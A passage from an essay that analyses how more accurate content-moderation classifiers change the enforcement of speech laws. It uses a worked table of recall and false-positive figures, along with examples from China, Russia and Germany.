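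To see how large these two effects are, suppose that 1,000 of a million posts are illegal and that the platform deletes everything its classifier flags. Of the illegal posts, 600 criticise the government and 400 are threats, fraud and other things that most countries ban.

| | Weaker classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Lawful posts deleted by mistake | 9,990 | 999 |
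| Threats, fraud and similar posts deleted | 200 | 360 |
| Critical posts deleted | 300 | 540 |
| Critical posts still online | 300 | 60 |

Someone who believes people should be free to criticise their government would object to far fewer deletions with the better classifier (1,539) than with the weaker one (10,290). But the better classifier also leaves four-fifths fewer critical posts for readers to find. If one purpose of free speech is to let people discover that others share their complaint, the better classifier does more damage, even though far fewer people are treated unjustly under the country's own law.

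The remedies also differ. Human review, appeals and published precision figures all reduce errors. A careful reviewer would clear the comment about the emperor if the history teacher wrote it. If someone wrote it to mock the country's leaders, the reviewer would delete it, as the law requires, and an appeal would fail. Only a narrower law, or a limit on what the state and companies may search, would help that author. Weak enforcement used to give some protection, because even thousands of reviewers could read only a small fraction of what people wrote. Cheap and accurate classifiers remove that protection without any change in the law.

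In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of officials online and concentrated on posts that might bring people together in protest. The central government can learn from complaints which local officials are failing. Where censors follow such a policy, a better classifier would leave up some criticism that a keyword list deletes by accident. How much would depend on the censors' instructions, which are not public and have probably become stricter since 2013.

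Accuracy may also have no fixed meaning when a rule forbids harming the national image. Engineers can only measure how often the software agrees with the reviewers, as Russia's regulator did, and the reviewers' instructions change with the news. A company could therefore report high precision even if nobody outside it could tell which posts were illegal.

Whether accurately enforcing a law does harm depends on the law. Most people want the police to find real threats, and supporters of Germany's ban on Holocaust denial want a classifier that finds more of it. Democracies also have disputed laws, such as Germany's law against insulting politicians, but Germans can campaign against that law and challenge it in court. In China, platforms may have to remove a post arguing that the state should allow more criticism.
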